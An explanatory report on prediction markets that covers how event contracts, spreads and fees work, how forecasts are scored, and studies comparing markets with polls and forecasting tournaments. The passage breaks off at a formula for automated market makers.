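# Prediction markets for ordinary users: how well they forecast and what trading on them costs

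## How a prediction market works and how its forecasts are scored

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The usual kind, an event contract, pays $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Its price moves between 0 and 100 cents as people buy and sell. Many people read that price as the probability of the outcome, so a contract trading at 60 cents has an implied probability of 60%.

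In 1503 people were betting on who would be the next pope, and by 1884 they were betting on US elections on Wall Street. Modern prediction markets date from 1988, when the University of Iowa opened a small one on that year's presidential election. Commercial exchanges began to attract large numbers of people around 2022, and most of their trading is now on sports.

An ordinary person can use a prediction market as a reader or as a trader. Readers check the price for free, as they would a weather forecast, and only need it to be accurate. Traders stake money, and to profit they need the price to be wrong by more than the cost of trading, and they need to know in which direction. A market can therefore be useful to readers even if most of its traders lose money.

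### Four exchanges

The University of Iowa built the Iowa Electronic Markets for research and teaching and capped each account at $500. Economists have studied its election prices for decades. PredictIt opened in 2014 as a project of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. Almost all its markets were on US politics, and for most of its life traders could put at most $850 into any one contract. Limits like these kept both exchanges far smaller than the two commercial ones.

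Kalshi, a New York company, opened to the public in July 2021 under a license from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets. A court victory in 2024 let it list election contracts, but sports make up roughly 90% of its activity. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026), a trade-press article, put Kalshi's share of trading in one September week at 80.5%, or about $15.7 billion.

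Polymarket lists contracts on subjects including crypto prices, sports, weather and geopolitics. It settles trades on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can inspect. The ledger shows each trading account, or wallet, but one person may hold several. Polymarket also runs a separate US exchange, which grew 21% in the week that ReadWrite covered, largely because of combination contracts, or parlays, which pay only if two or more separate outcomes all occur.

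Politics made these markets famous but is now a small part of their trading. In *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, written for the Pew Research Center, Radde (2026) traced most of that summer's growth on Kalshi and Polymarket to sports. In *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, Radde (2026) put trading on the 2026 elections at $2.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections and roughly $3 billion already on 2028. If the counts are comparable, trading on the midterms equaled about one day's trading on all subjects at the September pace.

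Reported volumes may not be quite comparable. Exchanges often report "notional" volume, which counts each contract at its full $1 payout regardless of what the buyer paid. A thousand contracts bought at 5 cents cost $50 but add $1,000 to the total. The largest figure in circulation, $123.6 billion for October 2026, is notional, so it is a poor guide to how much money people had at risk. It comes from the investment firm a16z crypto, as reported in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), an AI-written news item.

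### One contract from listing to payout

When Polymarket lists a new question, no contracts exist yet and there is no price. Say the question is whether a certain bill will become law by the end of the year. One person offers 60 cents for YES, and another offers 40 cents for NO. The two offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange matches them, holds the dollar, and issues one YES contract and one NO contract.

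If the bill becomes law, the YES buyer collects the dollar and gains 40 cents, while the NO buyer loses 40 cents. If it fails, the NO buyer collects the dollar and gains 60 cents, while the YES buyer loses 60 cents. Either buyer can also sell the contract to someone else before the outcome is known, at the current market price.

Someone must also decide what happened. Kalshi names an official source in each contract's rules. Polymarket uses an outside system that accepts a proposed result unless someone disputes it. Holders of a particular crypto token may then vote on the dispute. A contract's rules can differ from the plain meaning of its question, so the price is strictly a forecast of how the exchange will settle the contract. After US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026, holders of Kalshi's contract on his leaving office expected it to pay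 a dollar. Kalshi instead applied a clause on deaths and settled at the last price before he died. It later reimbursed fees and net losses.

A busy contract has many open offers, which are listed in its order book. In an example from Polymarket's documentation, the highest price anyone will pay for YES is 34 cents (the best bid) and the lowest price at which anyone will sell is 40 cents (the best ask), leaving a 6-cent gap called the spread. A trader who posts an offer and waits is a maker, and one who accepts a posted offer is a taker. The taker trades immediately but at a worse price, buying at 40 cents or selling at 34. Someone who bought and immediately sold at those prices would lose 15% of the stake before any fee.

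The screen shows 37%, the midpoint between the bid and the ask, but a taker cannot trade at that price. A large order costs even more per contract. In the same example, Polymarket has 4,200 contracts on offer at 40 cents, after which the price rises to 43 cents. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site instead shows the last traded price, which may be old if the contract rarely trades. Readers of an obscure market should check the spread before relying on the headline number.

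YES and NO orders share one order book, because offering to buy YES at 71 cents amounts to offering to sell NO at 29. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best prices for YES are 71 cents bid and 74 cents asked, so the best prices for NO are 26 cents bid and 29 cents asked. Makers earn money by buying both contracts. YES at 71 cents and NO at 26 cents cost 97 cents together, and the pair must pay a dollar. Kalshi describes such profits as guaranteed, which is true once both orders go through. If only one does, the maker may have traded with an informed trader, who knows or has worked out something the price does not yet reflect, and be left with a contract worth less than they paid for it.

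### Where the money comes from

Each pair of contracts brings in one dollar and pays out one dollar. Before fees, traders' gains and losses therefore add up to zero, however many times the contracts are resold. Suppose the YES buyer who paid 60 cents sells to a newcomer at 75 cents, and the bill then fails. The first buyer has gained 15 cents and the NO buyer 60, which together equal the newcomer's loss of 75.

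Fees make traders' combined profit negative. If the exchange charges 2 cents on the original trade, the traders together pay $1.02 and get $1.00 back. Their combined loss equals what the exchange charges minus any interest or rewards it pays them.

Exchanges pay modest amounts back to their users. Under the schedule in Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* that ran to 20 November 2026, makers received between 15% and 25% of the fees that takers paid, depending on the subject. In early December 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.50% annual interest on cash and open positions, but only to US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. A balance of $250 would earn $8.75 in a year. In March 2026 Polymarket was paying 4% a year on positions in a short list of long-running political contracts. Because users could earn interest in a savings account instead, these interest payments mostly offset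 the cost of leaving money on an exchange.

Shares differ from event contracts because a company earns money from its customers and its shareholders own a claim on those earnings, so they can all gain together over the years. Someone who buys and holds a broad fund of shares gets part of that growth without having to outguess anyone. An event contract has no earnings behind it. At settlement it is worth a dollar or nothing, and the person on the other side holds the reverse, so a trader who expects a profit must expect it to come from other traders. Some people may knowingly accept an average loss for the fun of betting on the outcome or as insurance against it.

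### What the price measures

The argument for trusting the price is that traders seeking profit make it more accurate. Suppose an aide knows that the bill has just lost three votes while YES still trades at 60 cents. The aide can profit by buying NO, and has reason to keep buying until the price of YES reflects the news. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general argument in 1945 that a market price can bring about the result one person would reach with all the information scattered among the traders.

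Manski (2005) thought this too vague to justify reading a price as a probability. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* works out what the price would be in a simple market where traders have fixed budgets, unrelated to their opinions, and care only about their expected winnings. Traders who think the event's probability is higher than the price spend their whole budget on YES contracts, and everyone else spends theirs on NO contracts. At a price of 60 cents, $100 buys about 167 YES contracts or 250 NO contracts. Each YES contract must be paired with a NO contract, so the market balances only when there are three YES buyers for every two NO buyers.

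A price of 60 cents in this model therefore means that 60% of traders put the chance above 60%, but it doesn't show how far any trader's belief is from 60%. If the YES buyers all think the chance is just over 60% and the NO buyers think the event is impossible, the average belief is about 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If the YES buyers are certain the event will happen and the NO buyers think the chance is just under 60%, the average is about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84%. These are the two extremes, and in general a price p fits any average belief between p² and 2p − p². The range is widest at 50 cents and narrows toward 0 and 100 cents. At 95 cents, it runs from about 90% to just under 100%.

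Two replies challenged Manski's assumption of all-or-nothing betting. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, responded to an earlier draft of Manski's paper, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, independently reached much the same result. Both assumed more cautious traders, starting with logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. If such a trader has $100 and puts the chance at 70% when the price is 60 cents, they stake $25, while Manski's trader would stake the full $100. The stake grows in proportion to the gap between the trader's belief and the price, so strong opinions count for more than weak ones. When supply equals demand, the price exactly equals the average belief, however opinions are distributed.

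That result assumes that traders' wealth is unrelated to their opinions. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that when the two are correlated, the price is an average of opinions weighted by wealth, so one rich trader can outweigh many small ones. They add that this weighting might make the price more accurate if people who judge well grow richer over time.

With other degrees of caution, the price no longer matches the average belief exactly, but it is usually close. Gjerstad tried hump-shaped spreads of opinion with levels of caution that economists had estimated from real behavior, and found the price within 0.8 cents of the average belief. In simulations by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the gap was typically within one percentage point when opinions spanned ten points, and it grew as traders disagreed more. They also examined the 2004 US election. On its eve, the contract on George W. Bush's re-election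 traded at 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of the public expected him to win. Under every set of assumptions they tried, the average belief that fitted both facts was close to 55%. This is a weak test because it uses the public's opinions in place of the traders', and because almost any kind of cautious trader would give the same answer at prices near 50 cents.

Manski's extremes also require opinion to split into two camps in a way that few real questions would produce. His bounds are best read as a warning about how much a price alone can prove. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post on his first draft, pointed out that advocates of these markets had claimed that the price predicts well, which it can do without matching the average belief. The average belief can itself be wrong, so the only way to judge the price is to compare it with outcomes.

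One distortion would remain even if traders were better informed. Money in a contract stays there until payout unless the trader sells, and on many exchanges it has earned no interest in the meantime. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) adds this delay to Manski's model. If a dollar today is worth $1.10 to traders at the payout date, and a contract costs 90 cents, buying YES makes sense only to those who put the chance above 99%, because 90 cents today is worth 99 cents at payout. Buying NO at 10 cents ties up much less money and makes sense to anyone who puts the chance below 89%. Traders in between stay out, and most of them would otherwise have bought YES, so the price falls toward 50 cents. For the same reason, the price of an unlikely event rises toward 50 cents.

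They found the pattern in 1,787 contracts on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Contracts trading at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. The gap was wider for political contracts, which paid out 10.9% and 92.8% of the time at those prices. It was also wider for contracts with more than 100 days to go, as expected if delay is a cause. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, show that prices can be pulled toward the middle even without a delay, when traders can stake only limited sums and start from different opinions. The interest that Kalshi and Polymarket now pay should weaken the effect of delay on the contracts it covers. There is still reason to think that a favorite a year from payout is somewhat more likely to win than its price implies.

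### Scoring the forecasts

The Intrade figures test calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In a well-calibrated market, about 20% of the contracts that trade at 20 cents pay out. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of how calibration varies by subject, describes earlier findings on prediction markets as "broadly positive but mixed".

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.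 A price of 60 cents scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of the same 20 events, 12 of which happen. One gives every event a 60% chance, while the other rates ten as likely and ten as unlikely.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Events | Happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
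| A | 60% | 20 | 12 | 0.24 |
| B, likely events | 90% | 10 | 9 | 0.09 |
| B, unlikely events | 30% | 10 | 3 | 0.21 |
| B, all events | | 20 | 12 | 0.15 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but B is much more useful. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so a market's 0.15 on one set of events isn't comparable to a pollster's 0.20 on another. A fair comparison needs the same events and forecasts made at the same time. Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both YES and NO, which doubles every score, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

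One event is not enough to judge a forecaster. If a contract at 60 cents pays out, the result is consistent with a true chance of 60%, but also with 40% or 95%. A single result often favors the worse forecaster. If the true chance is 60%, a market forecast of 60% scores worse than a rival forecast of 90% whenever the event happens, which is six times in ten (0.16 against 0.01, where lower is better). The rival's overconfidence shows only over many such events, when its score averages 0.33 against the market's 0.24.

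Testing whether a market's prices are accurate takes many events. If 100 unrelated events each trade at 60 cents and that price is exactly right, anywhere from 50 to 70 of them could easily happen, so 100 events are too few to tell an accurate market from one that is off by five percentage points. Related events provide even less evidence, because one national swing can decide dozens of state races. To account for this, Page and Clemen grouped their 1,787 contracts into 597 separate contests, counting all those tied to Bush's 2004 re-election as one.

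### What a good score is worth to a trader

Good calibration makes a market's prices useful to readers, but it also means the average trader only breaks even before costs. If contracts at 60 cents pay out 60% of the time, a buyer gains 40 cents in six cases out of ten and loses 60 cents in the other four, for an average of zero. A taker who pays 61 cents plus a 1-cent fee for the same contract still loses 2 cents on average.

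Poor calibration does not automatically help the trader either. The Intrade contracts priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time, for an average gain of more than 7 cents each. But the bias was strongest on contracts with months to run, and Page and Clemen found that, after accounting for the wait, only traders who discounted future money lightly could earn an excess return from it.

Even when the average result is zero, a few informed traders and fast market makers can win a lot of money from many people who each lose a little. On Polymarket, most accounts lose money. These losses can improve the forecast, because the chance to win that money attracts informed traders.

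## The Iowa Electronic Markets against opinion polls

For years, the main evidence that prediction markets forecast better than opinion polls came from one small exchange at the University of Iowa. It opened on 1 June 1988, five months before the presidential election between George H. W. Bush and Michael Dukakis. University lawyers worried that it might break gambling or securities law, according to *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992). The founders therefore relied on an Iowa provision for betting pools among employees and admitted only members of the university. The 192 people who joined put in a total of $4,967, or about $26 each.

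The first contracts paid out according to each candidate's share of the vote. On the scale Iowa adopted after 1988, a contract on a candidate who took 53% of the vote paid 53 cents. A price of 55 cents was therefore a forecast of 55% of the vote, not a 55% chance of winning. In 1992 Iowa added winner-take-all contracts, which are the usual kind of event contract.

On the eve of the 1988 election, Iowa market prices put Bush 8.1 points ahead of Dukakis, and he won by 7.9. The final polls from six major organizations put his lead between 4.2 and 11.6 points. The most successful trader made $13.54 and the least successful lost $22.48.

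The exchange later opened to people outside the university, with accounts of $5 to $500. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission agreed to take no action against it as long as it limited risk and conflicts of interest (Gruca and Rietz, 2023, *Peering into the Black Box*). The exchange charged no trading fees.

### Prices against 964 polls

Readers already have the final polls by election eve, so an accurate market price then isn't much use to them. In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared prices with polls over whole campaigns, using every national poll they could find from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They paired each poll with the market's closing price on the last day of interviewing, before traders could have seen the poll's results. They left out undecided voters and third-party candidates, so that poll and price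 each gave a split of the two-party vote. Then they counted how often each was closer to the actual split, with ties going to the poll.

The market was closer than the poll to the election result in 709 of 964 comparisons, or 74%. That share was lowest in 1988, at 58%, which chance could explain, and highest in 1996, at 87%. On average, the market missed by 1.8 percentage points and the polls by 3.4.

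| Days before the election | Polls | Market closer |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 360 | 74% |
| 66–100 | 131 | 84% |
| 32–65 | 173 | 68% |
| 6–31 | 222 | 73% |
| Last 5 | 78 | 68% |

More than 100 days before the vote, the market beat the polls by a statistically significant margin in all five elections, with an average error of 2.7 points against 4.5 for the polls. The market did best between 66 and 100 days out, when seven of the ten party conventions took place. A convention usually lifts a party briefly in the polls, but market prices hardly moved. Averaging the polls in groups of five barely improved their accuracy, and the market was still closer to the result 71% of the time.

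The 964 polls cover only five elections, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. In 2000 the market beat 47 of the 49 polls taken more than 100 days before the election, but all 49 comparisons depended on the same final vote. A price that happened to stay near that result all summer would have beaten nearly all of those polls. The significance tests treat each poll as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

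### Adjusting the polls

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accepted these counts but thought the comparison unfair. Pollsters usually ask how people would vote if the election were held today, while traders forecast the vote on election day and can allow for the fact that big early leads tend to shrink. A fair test would first turn the poll into a forecast.

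To do this, the two political scientists worked out how much of a lead had survived in past campaigns. For each of the 200 days before an election, they fitted a straight line to polls and results going back to 1952:

final vote − 50 = α + β × (poll − 50)

The vote and the poll are both the percentage for the president's party, counting only the two main parties. The slope β is the part of a lead that usually lasts. It was below 0.4 at 200 days before the election and about 0.8 just before it. The constant α corrects for early polls that understate support for the president's party. For each election, they estimated α and β using only data from earlier elections.

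Suppose the president's party leads by 60% to 40% in a May poll, while the market expects it to get 55%. If β is 0.4 and we ignore α, the party's 10 points above an even split shrink to 4, so the adjusted poll forecasts 54%. If the party ends up with 53%, the raw poll has missed by seven points, the market by two and the adjusted poll by one. Berg and colleagues would count this as a win for the market because they compare it with the raw poll, while Erikson and Wlezien would count it as a win for the poll because they adjust the poll first.

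The comparison used forecasts for each day of the five campaigns, which gives slightly different averages from comparing poll by poll. The market's forecasts missed by an average of 2.41 points.

| Forecast from polls | Average miss (points) | Days when the market was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Latest poll, raw | 4.46 | 75% |
| Latest poll, adjusted | 2.13 | 45% |
| Week's average, adjusted | 1.7 | 37% |

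Prices did worst against the adjusted polls early in the campaign, when traders should have had their biggest advantage if they could foresee shifts in opinion. For months in 1992, traders expected a recovery by Bush that never came. Erikson and Wlezien also checked whether the market could improve on the adjusted weekly poll average. When the price differed from that average, the final vote fell on the market's side of it only 52% of the time.

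To compare the polls with Iowa's winner-take-all prices, they then turned each adjusted poll into a chance of winning. For example, if such forecasts had typically missed by four points in the past, a forecast of 54% would be one standard deviation above a tie, giving an 84% chance of victory. Between 1992 and 2004, these calculated chances were closer to the outcome than the market price was on 87% of days. More than 90 days before the election, the price stayed near 50 cents even when the polls were lopsided. Page and Clemen showed that the wait for payout pulls prices toward the middle, but this effect is probably too small to explain prices that close to 50 cents.

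The 87% figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers only four elections, and in each of them the polls on average gave the eventual winner of the popular vote a better chance than the market did. A forecaster who was too sure of the favorite would also have done well. Erikson and Wlezien also measured the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a measure that rewards overconfidence, unlike the Brier score. If the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% misses by 0.48 on average, while a forecast of 100% misses by only 0.40. The vote-share comparison is better evidence because it doesn't reward overconfidence.

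Berg and colleagues used raw polls because the news media report them, experts disagree about how to adjust them, and many other questions have no long record from which to learn an adjustment. They are right that the market price is the better guide for a reader in June who has only that price and a headline poll. But Erikson and Wlezien have the better argument on whether traders knew something the polls had missed, since the market's advantage disappears when the polls are adjusted with a simple rule that anyone could have calculated at the time.

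Their argument assumes that leads will fade as they did in the past, and that a forecaster in 1988 would have chosen this rule over others. With so few elections, the difference between 2.13 and 2.41 points shows only that adjusted polls did about as well as the market. The weekly average is stronger evidence that the adjusted polls did better.

Markets may be more useful where there are no polls. Erikson and Wlezien (2012) found in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* that betting prices predicted presidential elections far better before scientific polling began than afterward. Bettors before polling must have had other ways of learning how people would vote.

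A trader could have tried to profit by buying contracts on whichever candidate the polls showed to be underpriced. Erikson and Wlezien estimated that doing this every day would have returned about 1.4% on the vote-share contracts and 15% on the winner-take-all contracts, assuming the purchases didn't move the price. On a full $500 account, those returns would be about $7 and $75.

### Biased traders and an accurate price

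Traders on the Iowa market were not a representative sample of voters. In 1988 most were men, more than 90% were white, and students were the largest group. Their loyalties also affected their judgment. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis's supporters thought his side had done better, compared with 22% of Bush's supporters.

They traded on these opinions. On an average day, 62% of the Bush supporters who traded his contracts bought more than they sold, compared with 31% of the Dukakis supporters. Forsythe and colleagues did not think the two sides' biases had canceled out, because by election night slightly more traders favored Dukakis than Bush, yet the price correctly showed Bush well ahead.

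Their explanation was that a few "marginal traders" set the price. Suppose Bush's supporters will pay too much for his contracts and Dukakis's supporters will sell them for too little. A trader with a realistic view can buy from Dukakis's supporters and sell to Bush's, which keeps the price near the realistic estimate as long as the trader has money and contracts to trade with.

To find such people, the researchers looked for traders who, in the last three weeks of the campaign, had repeatedly posted offers close to the market price or had posted offers that others accepted. They found 22, all men, after excluding one trader who had sold everything to buy worthless Jesse Jackson contracts as a message to the candidate. The 22 had invested an average of $56 each, compared with $21 for everyone else, and their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero.

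The evidence that these 22 marginal traders were unbiased is mixed. In Bush contracts, the average net purchases of Bush's and Dukakis's supporters differed by 0.6 contracts a day among the marginal traders and 2.7 among the rest. In Dukakis contracts, the gap was nearly as large among the marginal traders (2.5) as among the rest (3.0). The 2.5 gap was not statistically significant, but the marginal traders' purchases varied so much from day to day that the test could easily have missed a real bias. Their higher returns might also have come partly from the spread, which makers earn even without a better forecast.

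Forsythe and colleagues also found little sign that new polls moved the price. An apparent effect over the whole campaign disappeared when they left out 25 August, the day students returned to campus and trading picked up. They took this to mean that traders had better sources of information than the polls. Erikson and Wlezien's results suggest instead that traders sometimes held on to mistaken beliefs when they should have paid more attention to the polls.

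### Pricing errors by makers and takers

Oliven and Rietz (1995), in *Suckers are Born but Markets are Made*, looked for trading mistakes that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the candidates. Iowa kept a separate order book for each contract, so traders could buy the same contract in two ways. Gruca and Rietz give an example from election eve in 2020. A contract on Joe Biden winning the popular vote cost 90.5 cents. A trader could also pay the exchange $1 for a pair of contracts, one on Biden and one on Donald Trump, and sell the Trump contract for 10.9 cents, which brought the cost of the Biden contract down to 89.1 cents.

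A taker who paid 90.5 cents made a pricing error. A maker could also make one, for instance by offering to buy at 90 cents when the contract was already available for 89.1. In the 1992 vote-share market, Oliven and Rietz found errors in 37.7% of 2,039 trades by takers, but in only 5.39% of 3,674 new best offers from makers. The counts come from an early draft, but Gruca and Rietz cite the same percentages from the version published in 2004. Gruca and Rietz found similar error rates in Iowa's 2020 winner-take-all market, about 40% for takers and 4% for makers.

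Makers were probably more careful than takers, but they also had an easier task. A taker who never thinks of the second route makes an error whenever that route is cheaper, and one who tossed a coin to choose between two differently priced routes would be wrong half the time. A maker errs only by posting an unusually generous offer. In 2020 most active traders made errors on some orders and not on others, so traders don't divide neatly into the careful and the careless.

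These errors cost traders very little. In 1992 the average taker's error cost 10.4 cents on a typical trade of about $8, or roughly $80 in total for all takers. In 2020 a single automated trader corrected nearly all the mispricing that makers created, typically within six seconds, and earned $186.52 over the whole campaign.

### Iowa and today's exchanges

The Iowa markets show that a price can be accurate even when many traders are biased or careless. Research on Polymarket also suggests that a small minority of traders sets prices. But the particular error that Oliven and Rietz counted matters little for a simple YES or NO question on Kalshi or Polymarket, where both sides share one order book and the two ways of taking a position cost the same.

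Erikson and Wlezien acknowledged that critics might dismiss Iowa as a "toy market" and that a larger exchange might do better. Trading in Iowa's vote-share contracts on the 2004 election came to $46,237 over the campaign. Because each trader could stake at most $500, nobody could earn enough to pay for serious research. A larger exchange gives informed traders more reason to take part. But Iowa's limit also stopped any one rich person from dominating the price, which could happen where people can stake millions. Iowa's record can't show which effect is stronger.

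Iowa's best results came from vote-share contracts, but commercial exchanges mostly list event contracts. Iowa's own event contracts did worse against the polls, though that comparison covers only four elections.

Traders' results are even harder to apply to commercial exchanges. Iowa charged no fees, so its traders broke even as a group, and nobody could lose much. Buying a contract and immediately reselling it still cost an average of 3.45% in 2020, according to Gruca and Rietz, all of it from the spread. On a commercial exchange, a trader who accepts an existing offer usually pays a fee as well as the spread.

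## The US intelligence forecasting tournament: markets against surveys of forecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence agency funded an experiment that tested whether prediction polls could forecast as well as a market. People in a prediction poll estimate how likely an event is, rather than saying how they intend to vote as they would in an opinion poll, and their answers are scored against the outcome. A prediction poll needs no exchange and no money at stake.

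Five university-based groups competed in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The tournament included 500 questions over four years, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. One was whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, before 1 January 2014.

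The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and compared ways of collecting their forecasts.

### Random assignment to a market or a poll

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports two seasons of the experiment, with more than 2,400 forecasters and 261 events. The project assigned people at random to a market or a prediction poll. In most other comparisons people choose which to join, so a market may do better only because better-informed people like to trade.

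The market had an order book, like those on Kalshi and Polymarket, but traders used play money and competed for a place on a leaderboard of earnings. Forecasters in the polls entered probabilities, which they could revise at any time, and competed on their Brier scores. Some worked alone, while others belonged to teams of up to 15 people who could discuss a question before each gave a forecast.

In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls were more accurate than the market when the researchers used a statistical formula to combine the forecasts. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

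The winning polls used both teamwork and a formula, while the traders worked alone, so this result doesn't show that stating a probability works better than trading on it. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared the two more closely by taking both kinds of forecast from the same people. On 113 yes-or-no questions, 535 traders had to state how likely they thought the event was before placing each order, so they were looking at the same order book when they gave both forecasts.

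### Combining the forecasts

Dana and colleagues turned the stated beliefs into a single forecast in three steps, using settings that had worked best in earlier years.

The researchers first kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question, because older ones miss the latest news. They then weighted forecasters by their records, from 0.1 for the worst to 1 for the best, and raised each weight to the fourth power. A weight of 0.5 became 0.0625, giving that person one-sixteenth of the best forecaster's influence.

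Finally, they pushed the weighted average, p, away from 50%:

final forecast = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

This step is needed because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If two people have different reasons for putting an event at 70%, someone who knew both reasons would be more confident than either of them. Random error also pulls forecasts toward the middle. If the correct forecast is 90%, for example, an error can lower it by much more than it can raise it.

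Suppose five people forecast whether two governments will sign a treaty this year. Two answered 30% and 40% before talks resumed, and the other three answered 70%, 60% and 50% this week. To keep the example small, we use these three recent forecasts instead of the latest 20% of forecasts. The forecaster who said 70% has the best record, and the other two each have a weight of 0.5 before we raise it to the fourth power.

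| Step | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | (30 + 40 + 70 + 60 + 50) / 5 | 50% |
| Keep recent forecasts | (70 + 60 + 50) / 3 | 60% |
| Weight by record | (70 + 0.0625 × 60 + 0.0625 × 50) / 1.125 | 68% |
| Push away from 50% | 0.68² / (0.68² + 0.32²) | 82% |

The final forecast has a Brier score of 0.03 if the governments sign and 0.67 if they don't, while the simple average scores 0.25 either way. The last step therefore helps only if the outcome the group leans toward happens more often than its average implies.

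In the experiment, every step helped. The scores below and the tournament scores in the rest of this section use the doubled scale, on which a constant forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier score (doubled) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of beliefs | 0.283 |
| Recent beliefs only | 0.249 |
| Recent beliefs, weighted by record | 0.217 |
| Recent, weighted and pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |
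| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the final beliefs forecast | 0.210 |

The gap between 0.210 and 0.227 is like the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% and giving it 66.3%, and is small enough that it could be due to chance. But averaging the price with the beliefs forecast was significantly better than using the price alone, and it improved the score on 85% of the questions. The traders' stated beliefs therefore contained useful information that was missing from the price.

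Stated beliefs were more accurate than prices in the first half of a question's life, scoring 0.232 against 0.271 (lower is better), but prices were slightly more accurate in the second half. The wait for payout pulls prices toward 50 cents, but this can't explain most of the early gap because it mainly harms calibration. The beliefs' advantage came mostly from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

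Dana and colleagues also suspected that some traders with useful opinions found nobody to trade with. But adding the beliefs of people whose offers went unmatched did not improve the forecast, so the cause of the market's early weakness remains unclear.

### Superforecasters

After each season, the project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each group to become "superforecasters", ranking them by Brier score in the polls and by earnings in the market. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared them with ordinary forecasters on 136 questions in the final season. One market had 122 superforecasters and another had 404 ordinary traders. The team polls had 139 superforecasters and 430 ordinary forecasters.

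| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team polls, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Choosing better forecasters improved accuracy more than choosing between a market and a poll. Superforecasters lowered the score by about 21% across the two methods, while the polls' lead over the markets was not statistically significant. A simple average of the superforecasters' answers beat the full formula applied to a crowd three times as large. When the researchers used only two of the ten superforecaster teams, about 26 people, the simple average still beat that larger crowd in all ten samples.

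Returning superforecasters could choose between the market and the polls, and 85 of 107 chose the polls, so the two groups were not randomly assigned. The poll formula also pushed forecasts away from 50%, while the market score used raw prices. When Atanasov and colleagues adjusted the market prices in a similar way, using a strength that had worked in the previous season, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the polls' 0.156.

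At that strength, a price of 80 cents becomes a forecast of 86%, which is close to how often 80-cent contracts paid out on Intrade. But the same correction would make forecasts overconfident on an exchange whose prices are already well calibrated.

Superforecasters are said to have beaten the US intelligence community by about 30%, a figure that Penn Today repeats. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) attribute the result to the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, not to superforecasters specifically. The intelligence community's forecasts came from an internal prediction market, so the comparison reflects differences in method as well as differences between the forecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since clarified that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate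 than any individual analyst.

Both methods could identify good forecasters, but polls ranked ordinary participants more consistently. Among those who used the same method for two seasons, the correlation between their rankings in the first and second seasons was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. One large bet can largely determine a trader's result for the season, while a single question has only a limited effect on an average Brier score.

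This difference did not show up among the best performers. Superforecasters who had qualified through market earnings later did about as well in team polls as those who had qualified through polls. Only 21 superforecasters came directly from the market, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

### Markets with an automated trader

The final-season markets did not use an order book. Traders dealt with a computer program, called an automated market maker, that was always ready to buy or sell. It set prices by a formula that the economist Robin Hanson had proposed, the logarithmic market scoring rule:

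price of YES = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

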